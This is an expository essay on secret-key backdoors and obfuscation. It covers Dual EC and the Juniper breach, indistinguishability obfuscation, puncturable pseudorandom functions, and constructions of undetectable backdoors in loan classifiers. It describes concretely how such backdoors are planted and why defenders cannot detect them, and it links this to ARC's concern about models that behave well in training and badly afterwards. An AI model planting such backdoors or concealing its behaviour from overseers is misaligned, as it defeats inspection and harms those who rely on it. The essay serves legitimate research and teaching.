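# Secret-key backdoors, program obfuscation, and what the key lets a defender detect

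## What a secret-key backdoor is and what counts as detecting it

A secret-key backdoor is a deliberate change to a program or trained model. Nobody can efficiently distinguish the changed version from the honest one without a secret that the builder kept. With the secret, the change can be easy to recognise, sometimes by running the program once.

Cryptographers have studied such changes since the 1990s, first in encryption devices and standards and later in machine learning. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, published a construction that hides a single altered output inside a program by scrambling the program's code. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that no efficient defender can spot the alteration. ARC's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*,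 adds that a defender who had the attacker's key could spot it easily. ARC is interested in backdoors because it worries about AI systems that behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. Such systems resemble backdoored models because both differ from good models only on rare inputs.

### The terms

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The model does well on the bank's own test cases, but anyone who knows how to adjust the last few digits of the amount requested can get any application approved.

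The *backdoor* is the firm's deliberate change to the function. It alters the output on certain inputs and leaves the function almost unchanged elsewhere. An application with the adjusted digits is a *trigger*, an input on which the backdoored function's output differs from the original's. The *key* is the secret the firm used to build the backdoor, here the rule for adjusting the digits. The bank is the *defender*, the party that has to tell a backdoored function from one without a backdoor, or a trigger from an ordinary application.

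With unlimited time, the bank could often win by trying every possible secret. So the theory limits it to *polynomial time*, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. Comparing every pair of items in a list of n takes about n² steps, or 10,000 for n = 100. Trying every string of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100, which is too many for any computer to finish.

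A quantity is *negligible* if, for every polynomial p, it eventually drops below 1/p(n) and stays there. The chance of guessing a random n-bit password in one try, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible, but 1/n³ is not. This distinction is useful because a defender who can draw fresh samples can take a test that beats random guessing by 1/n³, repeat it about n⁶ times, and be right nearly always. If the test's advantage is negligible, no polynomial number of repetitions makes it reliable.

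The lead itself is the *distinguishing advantage*. For a test that flags functions as backdoored, it is the gap between two probabilities:

| Pr[flag, given a backdoored function] − Pr[flag, given an honest function] |

A test that flags 70% of backdoored functions and 20% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5, and on an even mix of the two it is right 75% of the time. Guessing has an advantage of 0, and a test that is always right has an advantage of 1. Two ways of producing functions are *computationally indistinguishable* when every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* when the honest and backdoored ways of producing the function are computationally indistinguishable.

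Goldwasser and colleagues compare two ways of producing a model, honest training and backdooring, including the random choices each makes, rather than two finished models. Someone with a copy of each finished model can always tell them apart. The bank has no copy of the honest model, and it doesn't know which one to expect because honest training could have produced many different models.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given g(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time method finds an input with that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplication is the usual example. A laptop can quickly multiply two 1,000-digit primes, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, and according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can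 Hide Invisible Doors*, all cryptographic protocols rely on them.

### What the defender gets to see

One of the smallest possible backdoors starts with a program that reads a 256-bit string and always answers "no". Someone alters it to answer "yes" on one random string k and "no" on every other string. The string k is both the key and the trigger.

A defender with *black-box access* can only send the program inputs and read its answers. The chance that q queries include k is at most q/2²⁵⁶, so the defender's advantage is practically 0 for any feasible q. A defender who has k gets an advantage of exactly 1 with a single query, because on input k the original answers "no" and the altered version answers "yes".

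*White-box access* means seeing the function's full description, such as the source code or all the weights of a neural network. A white-box defender can easily find this backdoor, because k appears in the code. The attacker can hide k by using a one-way function g. The program then stores h = g(k) instead of k, and answers "yes" whenever g(x) = h. A reader of the code can still see this comparison, which the honest program doesn't contain, but can't work out which string triggers it.

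"Detecting the backdoor" can mean noticing that a function has one, producing a trigger, or recognising a trigger that somebody else supplies, and these tasks can differ in difficulty. A defender with white-box access to the improved program can easily notice the backdoor, and can easily check whether a supplied input x is a trigger by computing g(x) and comparing it with h, but producing a trigger is infeasible. Hiding the existence of the backdoor from this defender takes stronger cryptographic tools than a one-way function used in this plain way.

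*Static detection* means checking a function for a backdoor without considering any particular input, while *run-time detection* means checking whether the current input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on run-time detection, largely because the 2022 work had already shown that static detection can be infeasible even for a defender who sees every weight. They also point out that run-time detection is enough when the attacker gets only one chance to alter the model. That seems right, but a static test runs only once, before the bank puts the model to use, whereas a run-time test has to run on every application the bank receives, and each false alarm turns away an honest customer.

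### Missing secrets and buried secrets

A defender who fails to extract a secret may be failing for either of two quite different reasons.

The data may contain no information about the secret. Suppose Alice wants to hide a bit m. She tosses a fair coin to get a second bit k, and publishes 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The published bit is 0 half the time whatever m is, so even a computer of unlimited speed learns nothing about m from it.

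The secret may also be present but infeasible to extract. Someone who publishes the product of two large primes has, in a sense, published the primes, since only one pair has that product. A search would eventually find them, so they are protected only by how long it would take.

A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if no test given only the model, however slow, has more than a small advantage. It is *computationally undetectable* if only the fast tests fail. In the computational case, the secret is buried in the model, and a better algorithm would help a defender, as would the failure of the hardness assumption protecting the secret. The published data already determines the key, so having the key only saves its holder the search. In the statistical case, the secret is missing from the model, so no algorithm helps and the defender needs information from elsewhere. One candidate, which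 ARC raises for trained models, is a record of how the model was produced.

A single case can involve both kinds of secret. The best-known backdoor in the history of cryptographic standards does.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 1996 and 1997 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how the maker of a sealed encryption device could steal its users' secrets through the device's ordinary output. The device contains the manufacturer's public key and uses it to encrypt the user's secret into output values that would look random anyway. Only the manufacturer holds the private key needed to decrypt the secret. An engineer who opens the device may discover that it leaks, but still can't read what it leaks. Young and Yung called this kleptography, and Goldwasser and colleagues credit them with formalising the idea of a cryptographic backdoor.

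Even inspecting the algorithm Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, doesn't settle whether anyone holds a secret key to a backdoor in it. Dual EC is a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a little true randomness into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain its history and mathematics in *Dual EC*.

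Such a generator keeps an internal state, which it updates at every step and uses to compute its output. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output. Security protocols send some outputs over the network unencrypted and turn others into secret keys, so anyone who can recover the state from a public output can compute the keys derived from later outputs.

Dual EC computes with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x, y) satisfying an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. Points can be added together, and for a whole number s, sP means the sum of s copies of P. Computing sP from s and P is quick. Recovering s from P and sP is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern cryptography relies on this being infeasible. Multiplying a point is therefore another one-way function.

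The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. Write x(·) for the x-coordinate of a point, and let s₁ be the current state. The generator computes

- r₁ = x(s₁Q), from which it takes its output, and
- s₂ = x(s₁P), which becomes the next state.

Now suppose that someone knows a number d with P = dQ, and sees r₁.

1. Put r₁ into the curve equation and solve for y. This gives the point R = s₁Q, up to a sign that makes no difference, because a point and its negative have the same x-coordinate.
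2. Multiply by d. Then dR = d·s₁Q = s₁·dQ = s₁P.
3. Take the x-coordinate of the result, which is s₂.

The attacker never learns s₁ and doesn't need it. From s₂ on, the generator holds no surprises.

On the usual curve, r₁ has 256 bits, but the generator discards the top 16 before releasing the rest, so the attacker has to try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of filling in the missing bits. About half of them fail at step 1 because no point on the curve has that x-coordinate. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, count roughly 2¹⁵ remaining candidate states in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, the slides of a talk they gave in August 2007. The attacker computes the next output from each candidate and rejects those that don't match the generator's actual output. In their experiments, which used a Q they made themselves, 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state.

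(Dual EC fits the vocabulary above imperfectly. It has no trigger, since the generator never misbehaves on a chosen input. What the key d gives its holder is prediction. The asymmetry between the holder and everyone else is the same.)

The existence of d is not evidence that somebody knows it. The points on this curve form a group of prime order, and in such a group every pair of points other than the zero point has a d. For example, take a group of 11 elements with a nonzero point G, and let P = G and Q = 7G. Then d = 8, because 8 × 7 = 56, which is one more than a multiple of 11. If Q were 3G, d would be 4, and if Q were 10G, d would be 10.

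An honest designer picks Q at random. A dishonest one picks d at random, computes the corresponding Q, and keeps d. Q is equally likely to be any nonzero point in both cases, so every test on P and Q has an advantage of exactly 0 in telling the two designers apart, however long it runs. P and Q therefore can't reveal whether anyone kept d. They do completely determine the number d itself, but computing it from them means solving a discrete logarithm in a group of roughly 2²⁵⁶ elements. Checking a proposed d takes only a single multiplication.

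Outsiders could have checked Q if its designer had derived it by a public procedure that left no room for choosing d first, because they could have repeated the procedure and compared the results. John Kelsey of NIST asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that July, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could also have been generated in a canonical way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues observe that the random private key Johnson described is the secret that unlocks the backdoor.

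### The warning of 2007 and the reports of 2013

Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse anyone. They claimed that the generator's unpredictability rested on one instance of the discrete logarithm problem, and that outsiders could not know whether the designer had held the solution from the start. Two cryptographers at the company Certicom had already found this weakness by January 2005, and Ferguson had taken it to a US standards committee the same year. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicized it widely in November 2007 with *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*.

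NIST wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'", and kept the algorithm. The statement was presumably true, but it gave little reassurance because no one could have found such evidence by examining the points.

In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE software library. The case against Dual EC thus rests on documents and people's conduct, because the mathematics shows only that a backdoor was possible.

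The actual d was still not public when Bernstein and colleagues wrote, so to measure the attack on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, they and their co-workers had to replace P and Q in four software libraries with pairs whose d they knew. On a 16-processor cluster, the attack took at most about two and a half seconds against the C version of BSAFE, which in effect exposes a full output block. It took up to 64 minutes against the Java version, which exposes only 28 bytes and so leaves 2³² candidates to try.

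A defender can block the backdoor without knowing d or whether anyone else knows it. Shumow and Ferguson suggested discarding about half the bits of each output instead of 16, which on this curve would leave an attacker with 2¹²⁸ candidates. They also suggested generating a fresh random Q for every instance. The 2006 standard already had some protection, perhaps by accident. If a user mixed extra input into the state between requests, an attacker who had seen only one 30-byte block could not compute the next state. A March 2007 revision added another state update at the end of each request, which made the attack work again if the attacker could guess the extra input.

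### Juniper, 2015

Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, added Dual EC to the operating system of its NetScreen devices in 2008, using its own Q. These devices run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the public internet. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened next from dozens of versions of the software. In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, which required no other change than updating the expected answer to a self-test. Juniper shipped the intruder's Q to its customers for three years, and announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) lists telecommunications companies and US military agencies among the customers that the breach may have exposed.

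Juniper had said in 2013 that it ran Dual EC's output through a second, conventional generator before using it, which would have blocked the attack. But the second generator never ran, because the routine that reseeded it set a shared loop counter to 32, and the loop that was supposed to call it continued only while the counter was at most 31. Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted individual VPN connections using only each connection's recorded traffic.

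The NSA uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for a weakness that only its maker can exploit. The intruder at Juniper didn't have to steal anyone's secret key, because they could replace the public constant it matched with one whose key they knew.

Black-box testing could not have caught this, because the output of the doctored versions appears to have been cryptographically indistinguishable from that of the earlier ones, as Checkoway and colleagues found. Someone with white-box access to a doctored version alone would have seen a constant, Q, that looked as random as any other. Anyone holding the intruder's d could have recognised the doctored version with one multiplication. A defender without d could have used a trusted earlier release instead, since comparing the two versions would have shown that Q had changed.

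But the comparison doesn't show whether anyone knew the d that went with Juniper's own, earlier Q. Nobody outside the company can say, and Juniper has not explained how it generated that point. Its first repair, in December 2015, restored its own Q, and it removed Dual EC in 2016. In a July 2020 letter quoted by CyberScoop, Juniper's general counsel attributed the break-in to an unnamed "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit".

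## Program obfuscation and keys that can be punctured, 2001 to 2021

Storing h = g(k) hides the trigger of the small backdoored program, but readers can still see the comparison with h. To hide the comparison too, an attacker needs *program obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that it still works but readers can't understand it. Programmers do this informally, sometimes for competitions such as the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, but messy code doesn't guarantee that a patient reader can't work out what it does.

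Cryptographers had their own reasons for wanting a guarantee that obfuscation would hide a program's secrets. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976, they suggested that a "one-way compiler" might make it possible. The compiler would scramble a program that encrypts messages with a secret key, and the key's owner would publish the result. Everyone could then encrypt messages, but only the owner could decrypt them.

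### The ideal of a virtual black box

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2001) defines an ideal scrambler, called a *virtual black box*. Whatever someone can efficiently work out from the scrambled code, they could also work out efficiently by running the program on inputs of their choice. White-box access would then give a defender no advantage over black-box access. Even with the scrambled code of the program that outputs "yes" only on the secret input k, the defender could only guess k.

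The precise definition treats programs as *circuits*, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that read a fixed number of bits. An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. For every polynomial-time test A that reads O(C), there must also be a polynomial-time simulator S that only queries C and answers 1 almost equally often:

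| Pr[A answers 1, given O(C)] − Pr[S answers 1, querying C] | ≤ a negligible function of C's size

The test A outputs a single bit. If it could output more, the definition would fail, because A could copy out the scrambled code, while a simulator that only makes queries can't produce any working program for a function that is hard to learn from examples. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the weakest version they could state, and proved that no obfuscator can meet even this one for all programs.

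The counterexample starts with two programs built from random k-bit strings α and β. Program C returns β on input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who receives scrambled versions of C and D can run the scrambled D on the scrambled C and get 1. If they had received Z, a program that always returns zeros, in place of C, they would have got 0, unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. One run therefore distinguishes C from Z with an advantage of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This works however thorough the scrambling is, because D tests only the submitted program's behavior, which scrambling preserves.

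Someone with only query access cannot distinguish C from Z unless they happen to query α. D returns 0 unless they submit a program that maps α to β, which they don't have. Their advantage in distinguishing C from Z is therefore exponentially small in k.

Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program that nobody can obfuscate. The program uses a selector bit, running C on input (0, x) and D on input (1, x). Anyone who holds the code can recover the two halves by fixing that bit.

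This argument does not apply directly to circuits, because a circuit reads inputs of a fixed length and D would have to read a circuit as big as itself. A modified D avoids this problem by using encryption. It gives out encryptions of the bits of α, performs single gate operations on encrypted bits, and reveals α to anyone who submits an encryption of β. Someone with a circuit for C can use D to evaluate it gate by gate and obtain an encryption of β, which is impossible without the circuit's gates. This construction needs one-way functions, but an efficient virtual-black-box obfuscator would itself provide one, so the impossibility of efficient obfuscators holds without any assumption.

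Assuming one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues construct programs that even an obfuscator with unlimited running time cannot protect. Anyone given a program with the same behaviour as one of these can rebuild the original source code, although query access alone reveals essentially nothing about a certain part of that code.

They describe the example as somewhat contrived, and it gives a defender little reassurance. The theorem rules out a scrambler that works for every program, but someone planting a backdoor can choose which program to scramble. Wichs and Zirdelis note in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* that the theorem leaves open a weaker guarantee for all programs, or virtual black boxes for restricted classes. They pursued the second option for programs that compute something from the input and compare the result with a stored value, as the check g(x) =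 h does. The constructions that matter most for this subject use the weaker guarantee.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed the weaker guarantee in the same paper. An efficient randomised algorithm iO is an *indistinguishability obfuscator* if

- iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input, for every circuit C;
- iO(C) is at most polynomially larger than C;
- for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size and agree on every input, every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage in telling iO(C₁) from iO(C₂).

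The slides of a short talk by Waters and Sahai (2013), *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, illustrate this kind of obfuscation with the formulas a(b + c) and ab + ac. The two always give the same answer, but the first uses one multiplication and the second uses two. If a programmer pads the shorter formula with an operation that does nothing, then obfuscates either one, nobody can efficiently tell which formula the programmer wrote.

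The definition does not require the output to be hard to understand. For example, an obfuscator could search through all circuits of C's size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function. Given equally long circuits for a(b + c) and ab + ac, it outputs the same circuit, so no test can tell the two results apart. This obfuscator meets every condition except efficiency, since the search takes exponential time. But if C is itself the first match, the obfuscator returns it unchanged.

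In another sense, iO is the best possible obfuscator. Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient iO hides whatever any other obfuscator hides, provided that the programs get enough padding. If another obfuscator O′ hides a fact about C, we can pad C to the size of O′(C) and apply iO. The padded C and O′(C) compute the same function and have the same size, so their obfuscations under iO are indistinguishable. Anyone who could extract the fact from iO(padded C) could therefore extract it from O′(C) by running iO on it first. Since O′(C) hides the fact, iO(padded C) must hide it too.

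The definition guarantees nothing about two programs that differ on even one input. For example, one program might always answer "no" while another answers "yes" only on k. If the second program's code contains k in plain form, an obfuscator could leave k readable and still satisfy the definition. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program differs from the original on at least one input.

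Boyle, Chung and Pass partly closed the gap in *On Extractability Obfuscation*. They proved that if two programs differ on only polynomially many inputs, anyone who can tell their obfuscations apart can also use the unobfuscated code of both to find an input on which the programs differ.

When the two programs differ on only one input, the proof is a binary search. It builds a middle program that follows the original on the lower half of the inputs and the altered version on the upper half. The middle program behaves exactly like one of the two, so the test can't distinguish it from that one and must distinguish it from the other, which reveals the half containing the differing input. Repeating this within that half finds a 256-bit input after 256 rounds. With several differing inputs, the test's advantage can split between the halves at each round, but Boyle and colleagues show that the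 search still succeeds as long as there are only polynomially many of them.

This is enough to hide the comparison g(x) = h. Assume that g never gives two inputs the same output, so that k is the only trigger. If a test could distinguish the obfuscated backdoored program from an obfuscated program of the same length that always answers "no", Boyle and colleagues' search would recover k from code that contains only h. That would invert g, which is infeasible because g is one-way. So the backdoor is computationally undetectable to a white-box defender who isn't looking at any particular input, although a defender who has k can detect it with a single query.

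(The argument fails for the version that stores k in plain form. There the search would only find something that the unobfuscated code already contains, which contradicts nothing.)

### From the first candidate to well-studied assumptions

Nobody had a plausible efficient iO for twelve years, until Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) proposed one. Their slides, *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation, Or Sell Apple, Buy Samsung*, outline how it works. The obfuscator rewrites a circuit as a product of matrices, randomises the matrices, and encodes the entries so that outsiders can carry out only the intended computation. The method applies directly to shallow circuits (NC¹), and a further step extends it to general ones.

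The encoding relied on a new tool, multilinear maps. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, observe that every earlier iO construction needed some hardness assumption that its designers had invented for the purpose. Cryptanalysts broke several of these assumptions, and the rest involved problems that few people had studied.

Jain and colleagues replaced them with four assumptions that cryptographers had introduced for other reasons:

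- *Learning with errors* (LWE), from 2005. Multiply a secret vector by a public random matrix modulo p, and add a small random error to every entry. The result looks like random numbers. Without the errors, anyone could solve the linear equations for the secret.
- *Learning parity with noise* (LPN) over large fields. This has the same form, but most of the errors are 0 and the rest can be any number modulo p. Its origins lie in the 1950s, in work on random error-correcting codes.
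- *Pseudorandom generators in NC⁰*. Some function stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for a constant τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Oded Goldreich first proposed such generators for cryptography around 2000.
- *SXDH*, also from 2005. It concerns two groups of prime order linked by a bilinear map, an operation that combines an element of each into an element of a third group. In either group, someone who sees P, xP and yP can't distinguish xyP from a random element.

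Earlier researchers had shown that LWE, SXDH and the NC⁰ generators would suffice if combined with a pseudorandom generator that has part of its seed public and whose output is a quadratic function of the private part. Jain and colleagues built such a generator from LPN. The public part contains an ordinary generator's seed masked with LPN noise. The noise is sparse, so it corrupts only a few places in the output, which a short private correction can repair.

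Their theorem needs all four assumptions in a *subexponential* form, meaning that even attackers whose running time grows like 2 to the power λᶜ fail, where λ is the security parameter, which measures the size of the secrets, and c is a positive constant. This is a stronger assumption than security against polynomial-time attackers. Still, the best attacks known in 2020 on LPN in the required range took subexponential time. After this result, efficient iO no longer depended on a conjecture invented for it.

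Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026) note in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* that quantum attacks break the bilinear-map assumption, and that nobody has a quantum-resistant iO from well-studied assumptions. Attackers have also broken several of the newer assumptions proposed as replacements. Barhoush and colleagues cite a result by Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum that an iO for all circuits, secure against unlimited computing power, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists think that very unlikely, so designers can't expect to avoid hardness assumptions altogether. Whatever iO conceals is still in the code, buried in the sense of the earlier distinction.

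All of this is still theory. In the June 2026 revision of their abstract for *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write that iO "remains far from practical". Recent schemes build iO out of functional encryption, in which each key reveals one chosen function of the message. To run the obfuscated program, a user has to repeat the encryption procedure for every bit of input. Suegami and colleagues replace the repetition with matrix products and estimate that this conversion step becomes at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster, a figure that mostly reflects how slow the old step was. Decryption still accounts for most of the computation, and the improvement relies on newer lattice assumptions, one of which they introduced.

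The *Machina iO* roadmap from PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, sets a 2026 target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input (eight characters of text), and lists the whole project as 10% complete. For now, iO is useful for proving what no efficient defender can do, but nobody can use it to obfuscate a large neural network.

### A keyed function with one output missing

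A defender could detect a trigger for the obfuscated check g(x) = h at run time. The honest program never outputs "yes", so a "yes" on the current input is enough to flag that input as a trigger. An attacker can fool a defender who sees the trigger only if the honest function's correct outputs are hard to predict.

A *pseudorandom function* F takes a secret key K and an input x. Anyone with K can compute F(K, x) quickly. Someone without K can't efficiently distinguish F from a function whose every output came from coin tosses, even if they can ask for the outputs on any inputs they like. An attacker who uses F to build a backdoor has to keep K secret, and K is different from the trigger k.

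In a *puncturable* pseudorandom function F, the owner of the secret key K can pick an input x* and derive a punctured key K{x*}. The punctured key gives the same outputs as K on every input except x*. At x*, someone who holds K{x*} can't efficiently distinguish the true output F(K, x*) from a random string.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had published a suitable function in 1986, long before anyone thought of puncturing it. It needs a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Write G₀(s) for the left half of G's output on seed s, and G₁(s) for the right half. Now take 3-bit inputs, and put K at the root of a binary tree. The root has two children, s₀ = G₀(K) and s₁ = G₁(K). Each child has two children of its own, for example s₁₀ = G₀(s₁) and s₁₁ = G₁(s₁), and one more level gives eight leaves. The output on an input is the seed at its leaf, so

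F(K, 101) = s₁₀₁ = G₁(G₀(G₁(K))).

To puncture K at 101, follow the path from the root down to that leaf, through s₁ and s₁₀. At each level, keep the seed of the branch not taken, and throw away K and everything on the path. Three seeds remain:

| Seed in the punctured key | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|
| s₀ | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| s₁₁ | 110, 111 |
| s₁₀₀ | 100 |

These give seven of the eight outputs. For 256-bit inputs, the punctured key holds 256 seeds and covers all but one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs. Anyone who has the punctured key can tell which input is missing, because the branches it contains show which leaf was left out.

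The holder can't compute s₁₀₁ from the other seeds. The seeds s₀ and s₁ are the two halves of G(K), and the holder doesn't have K, so if G is a good generator, nobody can notice when both halves are replaced with independent random strings. Now s₁ is random and hidden, so its children s₁₀ and s₁₁ can be replaced in the same way. Then s₁₀ is random and hidden, so s₁₀₀ and s₁₀₁ can be replaced too. At this point s₁₀₁ is a random string independent of everything in the punctured key. Undoing the replacements for all the other seeds leaves a genuine punctured key next to a random string at 101. Getting there from the genuine output takes at most six steps, none of which anyone can notice.

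Cryptographers call this a *hybrid argument*. They connect two situations by a chain of intermediate ones, called hybrids, and show that no efficient test can tell neighbours apart. If no efficient test can distinguish any two neighbours with an advantage above ε, then none can distinguish the two ends of a chain of m links with an advantage above mε. For 256-bit inputs, the chain above has at most 512 links. If the best attack on G has an advantage of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the holder of a punctured key can tell the missing output from a random string with an advantage of at most 2⁻⁹¹.

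The construction needs only a pseudorandom generator, which can be built from a one-way function. Christiano and colleagues credit three groups, which published in 2013 and 2014, with noticing that one-way functions therefore also give puncturable pseudorandom functions.

Suppose someone presents a string and claims it is the output at 101. The owner of K can check the claim by evaluating F once. The holder of the punctured key can compute F at every other input, but can do little better than guess whether the claim is true.

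### Puncturing a key inside an obfuscated program

Waters and Sahai combined puncturable functions with iO in a technique they call *punctured programming*, which removes a crucial part of a key from a program without changing what the program does. They used it to build much of standard cryptography from iO and one-way functions, including public-key encryption along the lines Diffie and Hellman had hoped for.

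In their encryption scheme, the private key is a key K of a puncturable pseudorandom function F. The public key is an obfuscated program with K inside. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random 128-bit string r and runs the program on m and r. The program stretches r to a 256-bit string y = G(r) and outputs

(y, F(K, y) ⊕ m),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The owner of K recomputes F(K, y) from y and applies ⊕ again to get m back.

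An eavesdropper has the ciphertext (y*, F(K, y*) ⊕ m) and the public program, which contains K. iO alone doesn't guarantee that K stays hidden. The proof that m stays secret changes this setup in three steps.

1. Replace y* with a truly random 256-bit string. The eavesdropper can't notice, because G is a pseudorandom generator and the r behind y* appears nowhere else. G has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs among 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the chance that the random y* is one of them is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Otherwise, there is no input on which the public program ever computes F at y*.
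2. Puncture the key inside the public program at y*. The program never needs F at that point, so its behaviour on every input stays the same. Padding makes the two versions equally long, and by the definition of iO the eavesdropper can't tell which one the owner obfuscated.
3. Replace F(K, y*) in the ciphertext with a random string. The eavesdropper's program now contains only the punctured key, so they can't notice this either.

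After step 3, fresh coin tosses mask the message m, just as Alice's second coin toss masked her bit, so the ciphertext contains no information about m. We can compare two messages by following the chain forwards with one and backwards with the other, which shows that the eavesdropper's advantage in telling which one the sender encrypted is negligible in the real scheme as well.

Only step 2 relies on iO, and it compares two programs that agree on every input, so it doesn't matter that iO guarantees nothing about programs that differ. The public program also behaves the same way throughout. Christiano and colleagues later used the same two tools to change a program's behaviour at one input, adding a step that uses the unpredictability of the punctured output to hide the change.

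## The first provably undetectable backdoors in classifiers, 2022

The small backdoored program in the earlier sections answers "yes" on one secret string. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine the firm that trains the bank's loan classifier selling a "profile-cleaning" service to customers whose applications the bank would refuse. A single trigger isn't enough for this service, because every application must have a trigger close to it that the firm can find quickly.

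An *adversarial example* is a slightly changed input that a model misclassifies. Ordinary classifiers have many by accident, and anyone may find them. The firm wants adversarial examples that only it can find, in a classifier that the bank can't tell from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues gave two ways to get them. The first adds a signature check to any classifier, and the backdoor stays hidden only from defenders with black-box access. The second works for a particular kind of neural network, and the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who sees every weight.

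### Backdoor, Activate and honest training

Call the honest training procedure Train. It draws labelled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1. A backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor draws examples from the same source. It returns a classifier h̃ and a key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key. It returns an input x′, within a fixed distance of x, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

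The distance can be the number of coordinates that differ or the ordinary length of the difference.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if Backdoor's classifiers are computationally indistinguishable from Train's for any data source. The undetectability is *black-box* if tests for telling them apart can only query the classifier, and *white-box* if the tests can also inspect its full description.

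Although this definition doesn't mention accuracy, it implies that if Train's classifiers do well on fresh examples, Backdoor's must do equally well. Otherwise, measuring accuracy would be enough to tell them apart. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare among ordinary applications, and the bank cannot detect the backdoor by testing the classifier on examples it held back. The definition also depends heavily on Train. If honest training produced strange-looking networks, a backdoored network could look just as strange and still be undetectable.

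A backdoor is *non-replicable* if seeing triggers in use doesn't help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two outsiders. Both have the classifier h̃ and try to produce two nearby inputs that it labels differently, but only one can also submit inputs of her choice and get back the activated versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every outsider who sees activated inputs, some outsider who sees none succeeds almost as often.

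The definition compares an outsider who receives activated inputs with one who doesn't. Many classifiers have accidental adversarial examples, so no backdoor could guarantee that outsiders never find one. The outsider who receives activated inputs also can't submit any of them as her own discovery. Otherwise, she could pair one with a new ordinary input close to it and count the pair as a success.

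### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple checksum. They split the input's coordinates into n groups and pick a secret string v of n bits. The check passes if, in every group, the parity of the number of non-negative coordinates matches the corresponding bit of v. A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of v, but the firm can make any input pass by flipping at most n signs. When the check passes, the network ignores the original classifier and outputs the sign of one further coordinate, which the firm also sets. Anyone who reads v in the network, or collects enough triggers to infer it, can use the backdoor too.

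*Digital signatures* fix this. A signer generates a secret *signing key*, which she can use to compute a signature for any message, and a public *verification key*, which anyone can use to check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

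Suppose that inputs are strings of bits, and write an input as x = (w, y, σ), where y is a single bit and σ has the length of a signature. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To activate an input, the firm keeps w, sets y to 0 for "approve" or 1 for "refuse", signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the last part. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is now the length of a signature, so the input needs enough room to hold one. One common scheme uses 512-bit signatures, which would go unnoticed in a photograph but are hard to fit into the last digits of a loan application.

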